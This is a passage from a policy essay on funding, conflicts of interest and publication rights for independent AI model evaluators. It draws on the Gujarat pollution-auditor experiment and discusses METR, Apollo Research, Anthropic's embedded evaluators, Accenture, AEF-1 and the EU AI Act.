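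Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors, but plants could still look for an auditor who would give them a good result. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

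The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The changes lasted two years.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
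- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges measured again, 59 percent of the readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 or 6 percent of readings.

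Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the new system did not work only by attracting more honest people.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest but useful drop. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall result, and limiting the weight of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

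The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It can close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, which began in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at the affected plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. That comparison is weaker than the main experiment because something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat measurements probably mattered too, because auditors whose work had recently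 been checked by one became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

No result isolates the effect of the central pool. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would do much on its own, because a plant that still chose its auditor could choose a lenient one.

This is a problem for proposals to pool the labs' money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene its founding members to provide the first money. A pool would stop a lab from punishing one evaluator by withholding its fee. But if each lab still chose its own evaluator, strict ones would get less work, and if the labs controlled the fund, evaluators would depend on all of them at once. In Gujarat, factory owners controlled neither the money nor the assignments.

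A second evaluator can run the same test on the same AI model, which is easier than re-measuring a factory whose output changes from day to day. But judgments about whether a model's overall risk is acceptable can't be checked against an agreed answer, so paying evaluators for accuracy could reward only the more mechanical part of their work.

The Gujarat auditors were also mostly inventing numbers, and they must have known it. The bias in the bargaining experiments was less deliberate, and a flat fee did not remove it. Random assignment may help with that bias too, because an auditor who did not win the client and cannot keep it has less reason to feel loyal. The Gujarat experiment did not test this separately.

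### What the evaluators promise

Outside evaluators of AI models have written their own rules on money, and they disagree about fees. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, is funded by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. That rule has become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, was earlier open to such gifts if they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

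METR still gets free tokens from the labs, meaning it can run their models without charge. It makes "significant" use of them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its donors can also have indirect stakes in the labs. They include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR's ban does not cover these donors because they are not lab employees. But METR has so many donors that it could probably do without any one of them.

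According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, asks its clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops a better system. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. An employee with a financial interest in such an organization must stay out of that evaluation.

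A fee that doesn't depend on the result is necessary but not enough. As the Gujarat plants show, an auditor can tailor this year's report to win next year's contract. Apollo's published recusal rule also leaves out competitors, so an employee who owned Anthropic shares could still test OpenAI's models.

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It now also builds commercial tools for monitoring AI agents, and planned to offer them first to companies at the forefront of developing or using agents. A lab could therefore buy both software and tests from Apollo. The 2025 policy does not mention product sales. Nobody appears to have alleged that such sales have affected an evaluation, but financial auditors now face legal limits on selling other services to the companies they audit.

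An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its fee, because a lab that can suppress a bad report doesn't need to influence it. Apollo treats each new project as confidential at first and then decides how much to release. METR worked for some time under terms that let a lab make the final decision on publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

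Anthropic let METR publish its critical review without removing anything. The company had argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic's main support was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%." Five initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but METR found that one had never directly said so.

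This is decent evidence that an unpaid evaluator can criticize a lab even when the lab can veto publication. But we can't tell from one published review what would happen to a more damaging one. Anthropic had let METR tell people the review was under way, though, so outsiders would at least have noticed if it had never appeared.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

The veto did not last. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team roughly the access of an employee. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot block publication of their findings.

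Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, meaning that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than anything Anthropic is known to ask of the directors its trust elects.

METR easily meets the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder to meet, because its evaluators work inside Anthropic only for as long as the company lets them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the labs, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that some lab staff work in the same shared research center. SE Gyges points out that an accountant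 would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

The point about authority is correct, but withdrawing access would have consequences for the company. If Anthropic sent six evaluators home after a bad report, they could say so in public, and the company would have trouble explaining the decision to customers and regulators. A fixed term of two years, with a public explanation if either side ended it early, would discourage withdrawal further. The social ties are harder to deal with. METR could assign people without close friends at the company, though with a team of this size it may not have many to choose from.

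Anthropic's other main evaluator, the listed consulting company Accenture, has a more familiar conflict, because Anthropic will pay it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture's AI business Faculty, in which Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford once held stakes, will lead the evaluations. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

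Even if Anthropic paid Accenture a billion dollars over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could survive losing the contract. The loss might hurt Faculty much more, as losing Enron would have hurt Andersen's Houston office.

Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic also go beyond evaluation fees. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A report that frightened companies away from Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, and a ban on owning Anthropic shares would not affect this interest. The cleanest solution would be to give the evaluation work to a firm that doesn't sell Claude. If Anthropic wants to keep Accenture, METR could repeat a random sample of Accenture's tests.

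Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would make such checks easier. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. A second team could then test the same claims. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to punish plants, whereas at Anthropic the executives decide what to do about a bad report.

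### Common rules for evaluators

An evaluator that insists on strict terms can lose the work to one that doesn't, which is a reason for the whole field to adopt the same terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If enough evaluators follow it, a lab can't avoid those conditions by choosing a different evaluator. But the standard is voluntary, and a large consulting company could take the work without adopting it.

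AVERI's 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI auditing*, would have auditors examine a whole company instead of a single model. Its safeguards for independence include disclosure of conflicts of interest and restrictions on auditors' finances. It sets out four levels of audit, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Independence matters more at the higher levels, where the auditor works alongside the company's staff for months and a bad finding could do the company more harm.

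Brundage's institute hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits if governments don't. Insurers would be useful payers because they lose money when a model that passed its audit causes an accident. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Insurers would still have a reason to prefer cheap audits, and they would care only about the harm they had agreed to cover.

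The European Union has gone furthest in making outside evaluation a matter of law rather than of the labs' permission. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from a model. Members must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from nobody, and publicly declare their interests. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The company does not choose these experts or decide whether they may come back, and the Commission can require it to give access.

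The Act requires experts to be independent but sets no limit on the shares they may own, and it leaves the AI Office to set up procedures for managing conflicts of interest. A flat ban on owning shares, like the one for financial auditors, would be easier to check.

### Would strict rules leave enough evaluators?

The strongest reason to tolerate some of these ties is that few people can do the work. METR lists about two dozen technical staff besides its leadership, and placing six people in each of four labs would take nearly all of them. Barnes has written that METR competes directly with the labs for talent, and that fundraising limits its hiring because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. Many of the people it might hire have worked at a lab and may still own its shares.

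The number of available evaluators depends heavily on whether the rule requires people to recuse themselves or sell their shares. Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead an evaluation and 60 of them own shares in at least one big lab. A recusal rule that also covers competitors would keep all 60 out of nearly every evaluation. If the rule instead required them to sell, anyone willing to do so would remain available.

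Selling shares can be costly for evaluators at private organizations, who cannot defer the tax as federal officials can. Congress could extend the deferral to people who join recognized evaluators. Former Anthropic employees can sell more easily now that the company's shares trade publicly, once any lock-up has ended. Former OpenAI employees may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale because it has not listed. Until then, they could work on research methods or training.

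In 2000 the SEC stopped applying the ban to partners who had nothing to do with an audit but kept it for those who could influence one. An evaluator could sensibly draw a similar line, letting its accountant keep some lab shares but requiring everyone who designs tests, writes reports or supervises that work to sell theirs. METR's example suggests that evaluators can also refuse the labs' fees, at least if they have generous donors. METR employs well-known researchers without taking money from AI companies, though it might have hired more of them with that money.

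A shortage of people is a weaker excuse for the other ties, because giving evaluators a secure right to access, or letting an outside body assign them, would not disqualify anyone. Those changes would mainly take some control away from the labs, and they might attract people who have turned down such jobs because a lab could ignore or dismiss them.
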